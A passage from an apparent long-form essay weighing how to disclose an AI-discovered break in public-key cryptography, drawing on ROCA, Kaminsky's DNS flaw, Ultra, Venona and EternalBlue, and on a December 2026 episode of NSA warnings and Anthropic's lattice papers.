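Many companies kept quiet about Spectre and Meltdown for seven months, while a much smaller group could not keep Log4Shell secret for three weeks, so the number of people who knew doesn't explain these outcomes. In both cases programmers had to repair the flaw in public code, where anyone could see the changes, whereas Infineon could work on its software in private. That advantage is shrinking if, as Silvanovich argues, attackers can now work backwards from almost any patch to the flaw it fixes.

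How the insiders used their time mattered more than how much they had. ROCA's eight-month embargo gave manufacturers time to prepare updates, but Estonia, with one of the largest groups of affected users, had only about nine weeks between first hearing of the flaw and blocking the affected ID cards. It managed because one authority knew which cards were weak and could disable them, and because the chips could switch to a different algorithm. Nobody had that control over Log4j. A longer embargo would have produced a better first patch, but a hospital still wouldn't have known which of its machines contained the component.

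### A break with no vendor

Suppose an AI system finds a fast way to factor any RSA key. ROCA suggests that an embargo could still work, since Estonia dealt with weak RSA keys by moving to another algorithm. Replacements for RSA also exist, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But with ROCA, it was clear from the start that one company, Infineon, had to be told. Every browser, operating system, bank and government that relies on RSA would need to act on a general break, and no single organisation could write the repair for all of them.

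The finder could start by telling the few companies that can protect the most systems. Browser makers and large cloud firms can change the encryption on a great many connections by updating their own software. Operating-system makers could replace the keys that authenticate updates, which is urgent because an attacker who can forge an update can undo every other repair. Companies have been moving to post-quantum cryptography for years out of concern about quantum computers, so moving faster would not by itself reveal a new attack the way the Linux changes revealed Meltdown.

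But each addition to the group makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking the secret in any month, independently of the others, ten organisations would have about an even chance of keeping it for seven months, and a hundred would have less than one chance in a thousand. A group large enough to prepare most users is therefore probably too large to keep the secret.

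The usual deadlines don't fit either. Thirty or 90 days is enough to patch a program but not to replace an algorithm everywhere it is used. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow more time when a standard or specification has to change, but neither gives a figure. Project Zero publishes on the deadline whether or not a fix is ready, on the grounds that a report describes only one part of an attack. That reasoning would not apply to a factoring method, which is a complete attack by itself.

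The finder also could not safely copy Project Zero's practice of announcing that a flaw exists while withholding the details. Project Zero considers such notices harmless because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. Few people assume that RSA has a fast break, so the notice itself would be an idea hazard. Bernstein and Lange had more information than a bare notice would give, but they also had only two weeks.

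The objection to a privileged group would also be hard to answer. Outsiders would have little chance of detecting a member who misused the method to read stored messages, because the member would never have to access the victim's computer.

Something like this private notice was under way in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the companies had told the government privately, and cites a US official who said this was a different discovery from the theoretical results Anthropic had published that week. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that officials were bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and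 critical infrastructure operators. The agencies did not name the affected systems and said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

A few days earlier, twenty-one independent cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose a break and whom to notify. The group could act as a coordinator, as CERT/CC does for software, but as of 30 November it had not explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

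At least one infrastructure company, Cloudflare, received a briefing. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote about the briefing on 2 December and said the company could not yet share all the details. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. Companies without a briefing had to set their own target dates based on an official warning that did not specify an algorithm.

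## The case for urging replacement before revealing the flaw

People who hold the third view would tell everyone to stop using the broken algorithm and explain why later. The finder would say what to replace and what to use instead, give people some reason to believe the warning, and publish the method once enough of them have switched.

A public warning avoids the leaks that would threaten an embargo on a general break, because most organisations can replace the broken method without knowing the secret. An administrator who moves a server to ML-KEM does the same work whether the old method was broken by a quantum computer or by new mathematics, so a few people can keep the attack secret while millions act on the warning. This works less well for an error in a program, because programmers need to know where the error is to fix it.

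The plan fails if no sound replacement exists, if people ignore the warning, or if someone else works out the attack before most users have switched. It is also hard to tell when enough users have switched. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that about two-thirds of the traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption, but it also cites a survey in which 60% of systems had not yet been upgraded. Someone who looked only at the first figure could publish the flaw while many machines were still exposed.

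### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A computer usually sends its query to a resolver, a server that gets the answer from the machine responsible for the name and stores it for next time. In 2008 many resolvers checked that an answer was genuine mainly by matching a 16-bit number attached to the query. An attacker who sent a forged answer had a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing that number. Engineers had tolerated this because, after a failed attempt, the resolver stored the real answer and might not send another query for that name for a day.

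Early that year the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer for any of them, so it sends a new query each time, and each query gives the attacker another guess. A forged answer can also name a new server as responsible for all of example.com, so one correct guess lets the attacker send everyone who uses that resolver to a fake copy of a bank's website.

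Kaminsky took the problem to a small group of engineers at a meeting in Microsoft's offices in March 2008. On 8 July the main vendors released patches together. The patches made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels, so a forger had to guess two numbers instead of one. Daniel Bernstein had recommended this defence years before, so the patches revealed little about the new attack.

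Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference in August. Some doubted that he had found anything new, but two of them vouched for him after he told them the details in private. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess, and a security company that knew the details posted a confirmation by mistake. Attack programs appeared within days.

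A small group had kept the secret for more than three months, but it lasted only 13 days after the public learned that a serious flaw existed. Those days were still useful. Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their resolvers, and the share of vulnerable results fell from 86% just after the patch to 52% later in July. Visitors chose to take the test, so the results don't represent all users. An administrator could also install the DNS patch in an afternoon, whereas replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes far longer.

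### Proving a flaw without showing it

Kaminsky had to rely on trusted people to vouch for him. Someone with a fast factoring method could give stronger evidence by inviting strangers to send newly generated RSA numbers and returning the factors. This demonstration is impossible if the attack needs a machine that hasn't been built.

Google's researchers faced this problem in March 2026, when they published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They had designed a more efficient circuit, the sequence of operations a quantum computer carries out, for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could run it in minutes. No quantum computer at the time was nearly that large. They published the resources the circuit would need but withheld the circuit itself, and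 supported their claim with a zero-knowledge proof.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

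When a proof is published, nobody is there to test the prover with unpredictable choices, so the choices come from a hash function that the prover can't steer. Google's team committed to one circuit by publishing its hash. An ordinary program then measured the circuit and tested it on many inputs, and the proof showed that the program had accepted it. The tests covered the addition of points on the curve, a step the attack repeats, but not the estimate of physical qubits, which rests on assumptions about future hardware. A mistake in the checking program could also let a false claim through.

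The method removes most of the need to trust the finder. But it also shows attackers that the attack exists and necessarily reveals which system it breaks.

### The lattice papers, November 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had two sets of cryptographic findings, which the public often confused. Anthropic intended to publish one set, which was about lattices. The companies disclosed the other privately to the US government, and it was still secret on 4 December.

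Anthropic's main lattice result was a quantum attack that outperforms earlier ones only at sizes far beyond those ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Its existence became public before its contents did:

- **16 November.** Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The US government also received drafts before publication.
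- **20 November.** Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan published an article asking AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* quotes his warning that uncertainty "does real damage" and could prompt needless moves between schemes.
- **27 November.** Scott Aaronson wrote that he had "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, as Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports. He said it would not put systems in use in imminent danger, but that he had also heard rumours of breaks that would.
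- **28 November.** The *Guardian* reported the rumours and noted that no company had confirmed them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said they mostly concerned a fast factoring algorithm, according to Mediasat, and that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate threat.
- **29 November.** Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) puts the post at more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then said that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything.
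- **30 November.** Anthropic published four papers, and CIRG published its assessment.

During this period, Elon Musk repeated a rumour that AI researchers had cracked RSA-2048 (RSA with 2,048-bit keys). The rumour was false as a description of what Anthropic was about to publish, because the lattice attack had nothing to do with RSA.

CIRG's members come from universities and companies but serve in a personal capacity. Their assessment gave the public an outside opinion on how much the result mattered, which the rumours had not. They wrote that the attack needed vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the same standards, and those attacks were already far from practical. They expected improvements but could not say whether any would reduce the computation needed for a real attack.

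CIRG also recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography despite a warning about it, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It advised users to choose the highest security level their application allows and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one break would not expose everything. It also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives. This advice is relevant to any warning of this kind, since users who hurry from one algorithm to another gain little if the second one fails too.

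### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later the NSA issued a warning much closer to the third view. It told the owners of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and said that the AI companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". Yet, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports, the NSA also gave the assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat, in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office.

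The statements are consistent, because a threat can be serious over several years without being immediate, and the NSA was addressing systems whose secrets have to last for decades. But they gave a bank or hospital little help in deciding how fast to move. The Paypers notes that the joint statement gave no specific timelines or technical requirements.

The NSA's guidance nevertheless told people what to do. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists six steps, starting with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography. The NSA said that organisations could often reduce risk immediately by changing settings on their web servers, without waiting for a redesign. They can take the inventory and change the settings without knowing how the attack works.

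Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then said they "strongly support" the government's guidance. Arab News quotes Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, telling people not to ignore or underestimate the matter.

NIST followed late on 3 December with a short statement, which Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised an earlier schedule for retiring older algorithms, but did not say which ones. Soghoian points out that the statement did not seem to address the private discoveries.

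The public therefore had to take the warning largely on trust. According to Soghoian, NIST said very little, and the most useful technical information came from the NSA, an agency that many cryptographers regard as malicious. He understands that the people who know the details have agreed to keep them secret. CIRG could have vouched for the discoveries as Kaminsky's doubters vouched for him, but its assessment of 30 November covered only the lattice papers. A zero-knowledge proof would have been awkward because it would have had to name the target, and the agencies had chosen not to name it.

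### Complaints about the handling

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft of the lattice papers, said publicly before they appeared that he did not believe they affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block reports that on 1 December he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne told Information Age that there had been "little reason" to keep a result with no immediate implications secret for so long.

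The two-week delay can be defended. Checking July's AES attack had taken nearly a month, so two weeks was not long to check four theory papers. Outsiders had read the papers before publication, so an independent assessment appeared the same day they were published. Chen's 2024 lattice claim had no such review, and for eight days nobody could say whether it was right.

But Anthropic could have kept the review private and still said publicly, once the rumours spread, that the coming result did not threaten any system in use. That would have confirmed that a paper was on its way, but Aaronson's post had already made this widely known. Kobeissi's complaint seems right on this point. Murray's complaint is weaker, because immediate publication would have left the public to judge the papers without an outside assessment.

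When discoveries are kept private, critics complain that a vague warning causes waste and damage of its own. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes to working networks can take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the matter was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but asked for "a measured approach" overall, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

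Those who defend the warning reply that organisations had to make this move anyway because of quantum computers, so a false alarm would mostly bring forward work they already planned. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, called the lattice result an early warning "for free" and worried more about company boards that read the headlines, felt relieved and did nothing.

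This defence depends on luck, because governments had already chosen replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, and many companies had begun installing them. If an AI system broke ML-KEM instead, fewer alternatives would be ready, and an unnecessary switch would cost much more.

### Telling rivals where to look

Even a warning without details is an idea hazard, and the advice on what to use instead can also tell attackers where to search.

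On 2 December, people began within hours to search the NSA's guidance for clues about the flaw. The agency had told operators to find and remove several methods, and suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the same about P-256, one of those curves, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a wider sense than most people do. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

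As of 4 December, no agency or company had confirmed any of this. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that all of them already lacked approval for national security systems. The list may just repeat old policy. The advisory also came 30 days before a rule on new purchases was due to take effect, which could explain some of its urgency. Others read the notice differently. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an executive at a security company suggests that the RSA-2048 rumour itself prompted the notice. Wang (2026) speculates in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that AI had found a weakness the agency already knew about.

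It is hard to tell how much such hints help an attacker. Anyone who wanted to read internet traffic already had good reason to study RSA and elliptic curves. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint from late October that gave another, public reason to look at curves again. It presents an asymptotically faster attack on them, though nobody had reviewed it or worked out how much computation it would need against keys in use. The warning added the news that at least one search had found something, which may encourage others to keep searching with their own models.

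Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how much it speeds up replacement and how much it helps attackers find the flaw. Suppose that, without a warning, the number of people using a broken algorithm halves every four years, and an attacker finds the method after four years. Half the users are then exposed. If a warning makes the number halve every year but lets the attacker find the method in two years, a quarter are exposed. If the warning reveals so much that the attacker needs only three months, about 84% are exposed, which is worse than with no warning. With these invented figures, the warning helps as long as the attacker takes more than a year after it to find the method.

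The details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days, although a specialist could have guessed them in an afternoon. A new attack on elliptic curves might be much harder to reconstruct. The finder would have to estimate how hard before warning anyone, and could not retract the warning if the estimate was wrong.

A warning could also encourage eavesdroppers to store more encrypted traffic, because they would learn that they may soon be able to read it. The NSA said that adversaries were already doing this. Users who can't switch to new encryption would then lose more than they would have without the warning, though those who switch quickly would protect what they send afterward.

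Vague guidance also hurts defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service employs people who can read an advisory as closely as Valsorda did, but a hospital usually doesn't, and it may spend its first month replacing the wrong thing. If experts can work out the target from the guidance anyway, the agencies would do better to name the algorithm and withhold only the method. If the agencies think the name alone would let a rival find the attack within months, that is a reason against issuing any warning, since experts could infer the name from it.

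## The case for keeping a break secret

People who hold the fourth view would give no warning and publish no method. Some want to use the break, which works only while their targets still trust the broken system. Others want nobody to use it and think any release would help attackers before defenders could act. Both groups would stay silent, but the first, which might include a spy agency, hopes the flaw will last, while the second would be glad to see it disappear.

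### Secrecy to prevent attacks

Keeping a break secret makes the most sense when defenders could do nothing with the news. Suppose an AI system broke ML-KEM, RSA and every other practical way for strangers to agree on a key. Hospitals and banks would have nothing to switch to if they were warned, while an attacker who learned the method could start work the same day. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because publication can't be undone. This argument depends on nobody else finding the method soon and on the holder being able to protect it from thieves.

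The holder of a break can sometimes repair a system without revealing the attack. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main US cipher before AES. IBM's engineers discovered an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that tracks how small changes to a cipher's input affect its output. They strengthened DES against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret because it also threatened many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found it independently and published it around 1990. By then DES had protected its users against the attack for more than a decade without their knowing about it.

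But while the attack stayed secret, designers of other ciphers went on producing ones that it could break, and the unexplained changes to DES led critics to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. National advantage was also a motive for the secrecy. Don Coppersmith, who worked on the design at IBM, wrote in 1994 that publication would have narrowed the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

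Preventing attacks and spying are hard to keep separate as motives for long. Someone who hides a factoring method only to prevent attacks can still use it to read other people's messages, and a later director or government may decide to do so. Outsiders would be unable to tell which motive was behind the secrecy.

### Ultra

The best argument for secretly using a break comes from war. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers of the Second World War, especially those of the German Enigma machine. Each key press on an Enigma turned at least one of its wheels, then sent a current through them that lit up a letter other than the one pressed. Because the wheels moved every time, pressing the same key again usually lit up another letter. Sender and receiver had to start from the same settings, which changed every day.

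Hinsley (1993), who worked at Bletchley Park during the war and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described the scale of its codebreaking in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. At one point German forces, railways and spies were using about fifty sets of Enigma settings at once, and the codebreakers usually broke twenty to twenty-five of them. They found the most urgent settings by breakfast and could then read that day's messages as they arrived. With the help of an early electronic computer called Colossus, they also read some of the more complex "Fish" ciphers, which carried discussions between Berlin and the army commanders. Enigma and Fish together yielded 30,000 decrypted messages a month, rising to 90,000.

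This access could easily have ended. Early successes depended on mistakes by German operators, and for most army and navy traffic the British first had to capture key material. In February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic adopted an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes that autumn, shipping losses rose sharply. Hinsley thought that if the Germans had confirmed their suspicions, they could have secured the whole system by steps that were "not easy but not impossible".

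The British therefore disguised where their information came from. In the Mediterranean, they knew when supply ships would leave for North Africa, but before attacking one they sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it and report the sighting by radio for the enemy to overhear. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25. To explain why Atlantic convoys were avoiding the U-boats, the British spread a rumour through prisoners of war that their radar could detect a submerged submarine hundreds of miles away. When a German inquiry asked whether Enigma had failed, the cipher experts said it couldn't have, and the investigators blamed the radar.

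Britain concealed its codebreaking even from the Soviet Union, its ally. It sent Moscow regular summaries of German plans but attributed them to senior German officers who were passing news through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted, partly because decrypts showed that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. The cover story failed for at least part of the war, because a Soviet agent at Bletchley was supplying Moscow with actual decrypts.

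Bletchley Park's codebreaking organisation kept its secret while growing from about 120 staff in 1939 to 7,000 by early 1944. History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) puts the total at nearly 10,000 by 1945. Most of the staff saw only their own part of the work, all were subject to British secrecy law, and nearly all wanted the same side to win. A group of competing companies and governments would have less of each advantage, so Bletchley's success does not refute the calculation that an embargo shared by a hundred organisations would almost certainly leak within months.

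Ultra also survived because the Germans disbelieved a warning. *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a 2007 Times Higher Education review of a book by Rebecca Ratcliff, recounts that in August 1943 the U-boat command logged a report from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma messages, but the Germans did little about it.

### Thirty years of silence

*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) shows how the British government kept the secret after Germany's defeat, when there was no longer any Enigma traffic to protect. On 31 July 1945 its Joint Intelligence Committee declared that the existence of the intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed". Officials wanted to protect methods that might work against future enemies. They also feared that Germans would use the news to say they had not been fairly beaten, as many had claimed after 1918.

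A historian who compared German orders with British reactions might notice that the British had responded too quickly for any spy to have told them, so locking up the files would not have been enough to protect the secret. The government told its official historians the secret, made them promise to keep it out of their books, and screened the memoirs of generals and ministers. It also asked Churchill to paraphrase wartime telegrams in his history, because codebreakers who had the exact text of an encrypted message might have used it to read other British traffic from the same day.

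Officials expected the story to come out much sooner than it did. By the late 1960s they were planning a limited release of their own, and in 1974 the former air force officer F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought even this was too early. In a classified review titled *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, he argued that foreign governments could now judge how skilled the codebreakers had been in the 1940s, allow for modern computers, and replace their own systems. He may have been right, but he named no government that had done so. The value of secrecy after 1945 is therefore much harder to establish than its value during the war.

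### What Ultra was worth

Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it, U-boats would have sunk far more ships and German forces under Erwin Rommel would probably have taken Egypt, so the Allies could not have invaded Normandy until 1946 at the earliest. In a 1992 lecture, he said that decrypts saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping in the second half of 1941. He rejected the claim that Ultra won the war by itself. Britain survived until mid-1941 with little help from it, and he believed the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would eventually have won even without it.

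The four-year figure looks too high. Hinsley's estimate leaves out the atomic bomb, though he told a member of the audience there was a good chance that the Allies would have used it on Germany had the war continued. He gave lower estimates on other occasions, and the British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* gives his view as certainly one year and perhaps two. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, agrees that Bletchley hastened victory but doubts the larger estimates. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, he says that intelligence never wins a war on its own. He also points out that Germany was better at codebreaking early in the war, because Britain protected its messages poorly.

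Even one year would have saved a vast number of lives, so on any of these estimates wartime secrecy was justified.

### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

The best-known charge against Ultra's secrecy is that it led to deaths in Coventry, where German bombers killed 507 civilians on the night of 14 November 1940. According to a popular story, Churchill knew the target in advance and did nothing, because defending the city would have revealed that Britain was reading Enigma.

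McIver (2009) traces the story to three books, the first by Winterbotham. According to the International Churchill Society, Winterbotham wrote from memory that a decrypt named Coventry at three that afternoon and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street. Gilbert (2008) disputes this with documents from the time. The decrypts revealed a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata but not its target. A captured pilot had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts preferred more recent information that pointed to London. Churchill was on his way to the country for the weekend, but he turned his car around to be in London during the attack and spent much of the evening on a roof waiting for it. Once German radio beams showed that the target was Coventry, the Air Ministry sent fighters to the city and bombers to the German airfields.

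Gilbert's version is much better supported. He wrote in a magazine for Churchill's admirers, but he cites Air Ministry files and a private secretary's diary from that night, whereas Winterbotham was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. Tordella, who had no reason to protect Churchill, found Winterbotham's book full of errors, including a claim that the Japanese navy used Enigma. So Coventry is poor evidence that governments let people die to protect a break, although the need to disguise every use of Ultra shows how such a choice could arise.

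### Venona

In February 1943, US Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia began studying Soviet telegrams that the Army had been collecting since 1939. In this project, later called Venona, they found that many of the telegrams were reports about spies.

Soviet clerks encrypted these telegrams twice. They replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a one-time pad that only the sender and receiver held. If the codebook number for a word is 2714 and the next four pad digits are 6593, the clerk adds them column by column without carrying, so that 7 + 5 = 12 becomes 2, and sends 8207. An eavesdropper who sees 8207 learns nothing about the codebook number, because every codebook number gives 8207 with some set of pad digits. For example, 5555 does so with the pad digits 3752.

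This protection fails if another clerk uses the same pad digits for a different word:

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook number | 2714 | 2918 |
| Pad digits | 6593 | 6593 |
| Number sent | 8207 | 8401 |

The eavesdropper subtracts 8401 from 8207 column by column, adding ten wherever the result is negative, and gets 0806. Subtracting the codebook numbers, 2918 from 2714, in the same way also gives 0806, because the pad digits cancel out. She now knows how the two codebook numbers differ. If she guesses that the first is 2714, the second must be 2918, and she can check whether that number makes sense there. A wrong guess usually produces a number that doesn't fit.

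*Venona* (Hatch, 2022) suggests that the Soviets duplicated some one-time pad pages under pressure as German armies approached Moscow. They distributed the copies so that users could not tell the pages were duplicates. The pad's mathematics was sound, and the failure came from how people used it. After removing the pad's encryption, the Americans still had to reconstruct the codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner began doing so in 1946, and that December he found that a two-year-old telegram listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

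Most of the Soviet intelligence cables remained unreadable. doc.surf's *venona project* gives the share decrypted as 1.8% for 1942, 15% for 1943, 49% for 1944 and 1.5% for 1945. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) counts about 3,000 translations, many of them partial, but they helped expose Julius Rosenberg, Donald Maclean, Kim Philby and Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic secrets. The US Army had stored the cables for years before it could read any of them, a practice that security specialists now call "harvest now, decrypt later".

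Moscow learned about the American codebreaking early from William Weisband, a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall who was a Soviet agent. Philby, then a British intelligence officer in Washington, also saw Venona reports from 1949. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed many of its cipher systems, which cut off other traffic the Americans had been reading. Historians usually blame Weisband for this. Venona continued because the changes could not protect the wartime telegrams the Americans already held.

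The break also stayed secret, which made it hard to convict spies. Prosecutors who used a decrypt in court would have had to explain its source, and a defence lawyer would have attacked its gaps and code names. They needed a confession, which Fuchs gave in 1950, or other evidence. One telegram gave the real name of Theodore Hall, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him and was never charged. Weisband spent a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury, but he was never charged with espionage.

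Americans argued for decades over whether Julius Rosenberg had been a spy, even though the US government had evidence that he was and the Soviet government already knew. Some secrecy after 1948 is defensible, because Moscow could not know which messages the Americans had read or which agents they had identified. The NSA says the FBI, CIA and allied services were still following leads in the late 1970s. But it is harder to see what secrecy protected between October 1980, when the Venona project closed, and July 1995, when the first translations were released.

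### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in how Windows shared files over a network to run code on another computer without a password. In May 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence. According to the article, officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

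In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency then warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. The English health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The US government blamed two of its adversaries for the attacks, North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

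The NSA was only partly to blame. The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, and some victims would probably have ignored an older one too. NotPetya could also have spread using passwords alone. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the patch, and manufacturers would have included it in new machines. The agency told Microsoft only after the theft, when most of the time for a safe repair had passed.

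### How far the wartime cases apply

A fast factoring method would resemble EternalBlue more than Ultra. Knowing that Enigma could be broken was not enough to read it. By 1944, according to Tordella, the British had almost two hundred of the machines that searched for Enigma settings, and the Americans had more than a hundred of a more complicated kind. A spy who stole the idea would still have needed the machines, the radio stations and thousands of trained staff. A leak would have deprived the Allies of their advantage without giving it to criminals. But if a factoring method ran overnight on an ordinary computer, anyone who stole the description could use it at once.

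Ultra was also aimed mainly at machines that only the enemy used. There was some overlap, since Bletchley broke an Italian cipher machine made by the Hagelin company, and American forces sometimes used the same type. Today opposing sides use almost all the same cryptography, so a government that hid a break in RSA or elliptic curves would leave its own banks, hospitals and power companies vulnerable. It could quietly move its military networks to something else, but moving the whole country would amount to a public warning.

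In one respect a mathematical break is easier to keep secret than EternalBlue was. Software exploits have to reach the target's computer, where the target may capture and copy them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of related NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Someone who intercepts a message and decrypts it on their own computer gives the target nothing to capture. The danger is that acting on the message will reveal the break. To avoid this, the British sent aircraft to look for ships they had already located from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them.

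A modern rival would also be less likely to dismiss a warning than the U-boat command was in 1943, because it could ask its own AI system to look for the attack. The government may also not be the only one that knows about the break. More than one AI company reported the discoveries behind the NSA's warning, although the official whom Hindustan Times cites would not name them. A government that wanted to exploit such a break secretly would depend on private companies to say nothing and to keep their models from giving other customers the same answer.

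### The cost to people who go on trusting

While a break stays secret, people continue to rely on the broken system. The German navy used Enigma to send orders to its submarines until the end of the war, and according to Times Higher Education its codemakers did not accept until 1974 that anyone had read them. The Allies also relied on broken systems. Hinsley says that from 1940 until the end of 1942 the Germans read a British naval cipher used to protect convoys. In the first half of 1942, when Rommel was most dangerous, they also read the reports of the US military attaché in Cairo.

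In those cases the people who suffered were the secret-holder's enemies, but with a break in common encryption, most would be people the holder had no quarrel with. Doctors would keep sending records, and dissidents would keep sending names, over connections that somebody could read. Each year of secrecy would also add a year of stored messages that whoever obtained the method next could read.

Secrecy would also lead people to put off replacing the broken system. In the invented example of a public warning, the number of people using a broken algorithm halves every year with the warning and every four years without it. If a government keeps the break secret and thieves publish it after five years, about 42% of users are still exposed, compared with 3% after five years of warnings. A warning would probably lead attackers to the method sooner, but fewer people would be exposed as long as the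 attackers needed more than fifteen months to find it. Secrecy does better in this example only if the warning quickly leads attackers to the method, if users have nothing to switch to, or if the break stays secret until nobody uses the system.

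## Why the difficulty of breaking public-key cryptography is unproven

All four views assume that a fast method of breaking public-key cryptography might exist, and mathematicians cannot rule one out. They have proved that the one-time pad resists any amount of computing power, but its users must already share a secret as long as their messages. Nobody has proved even that breaking a public-key system must take a long time.

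### P, NP and random keys

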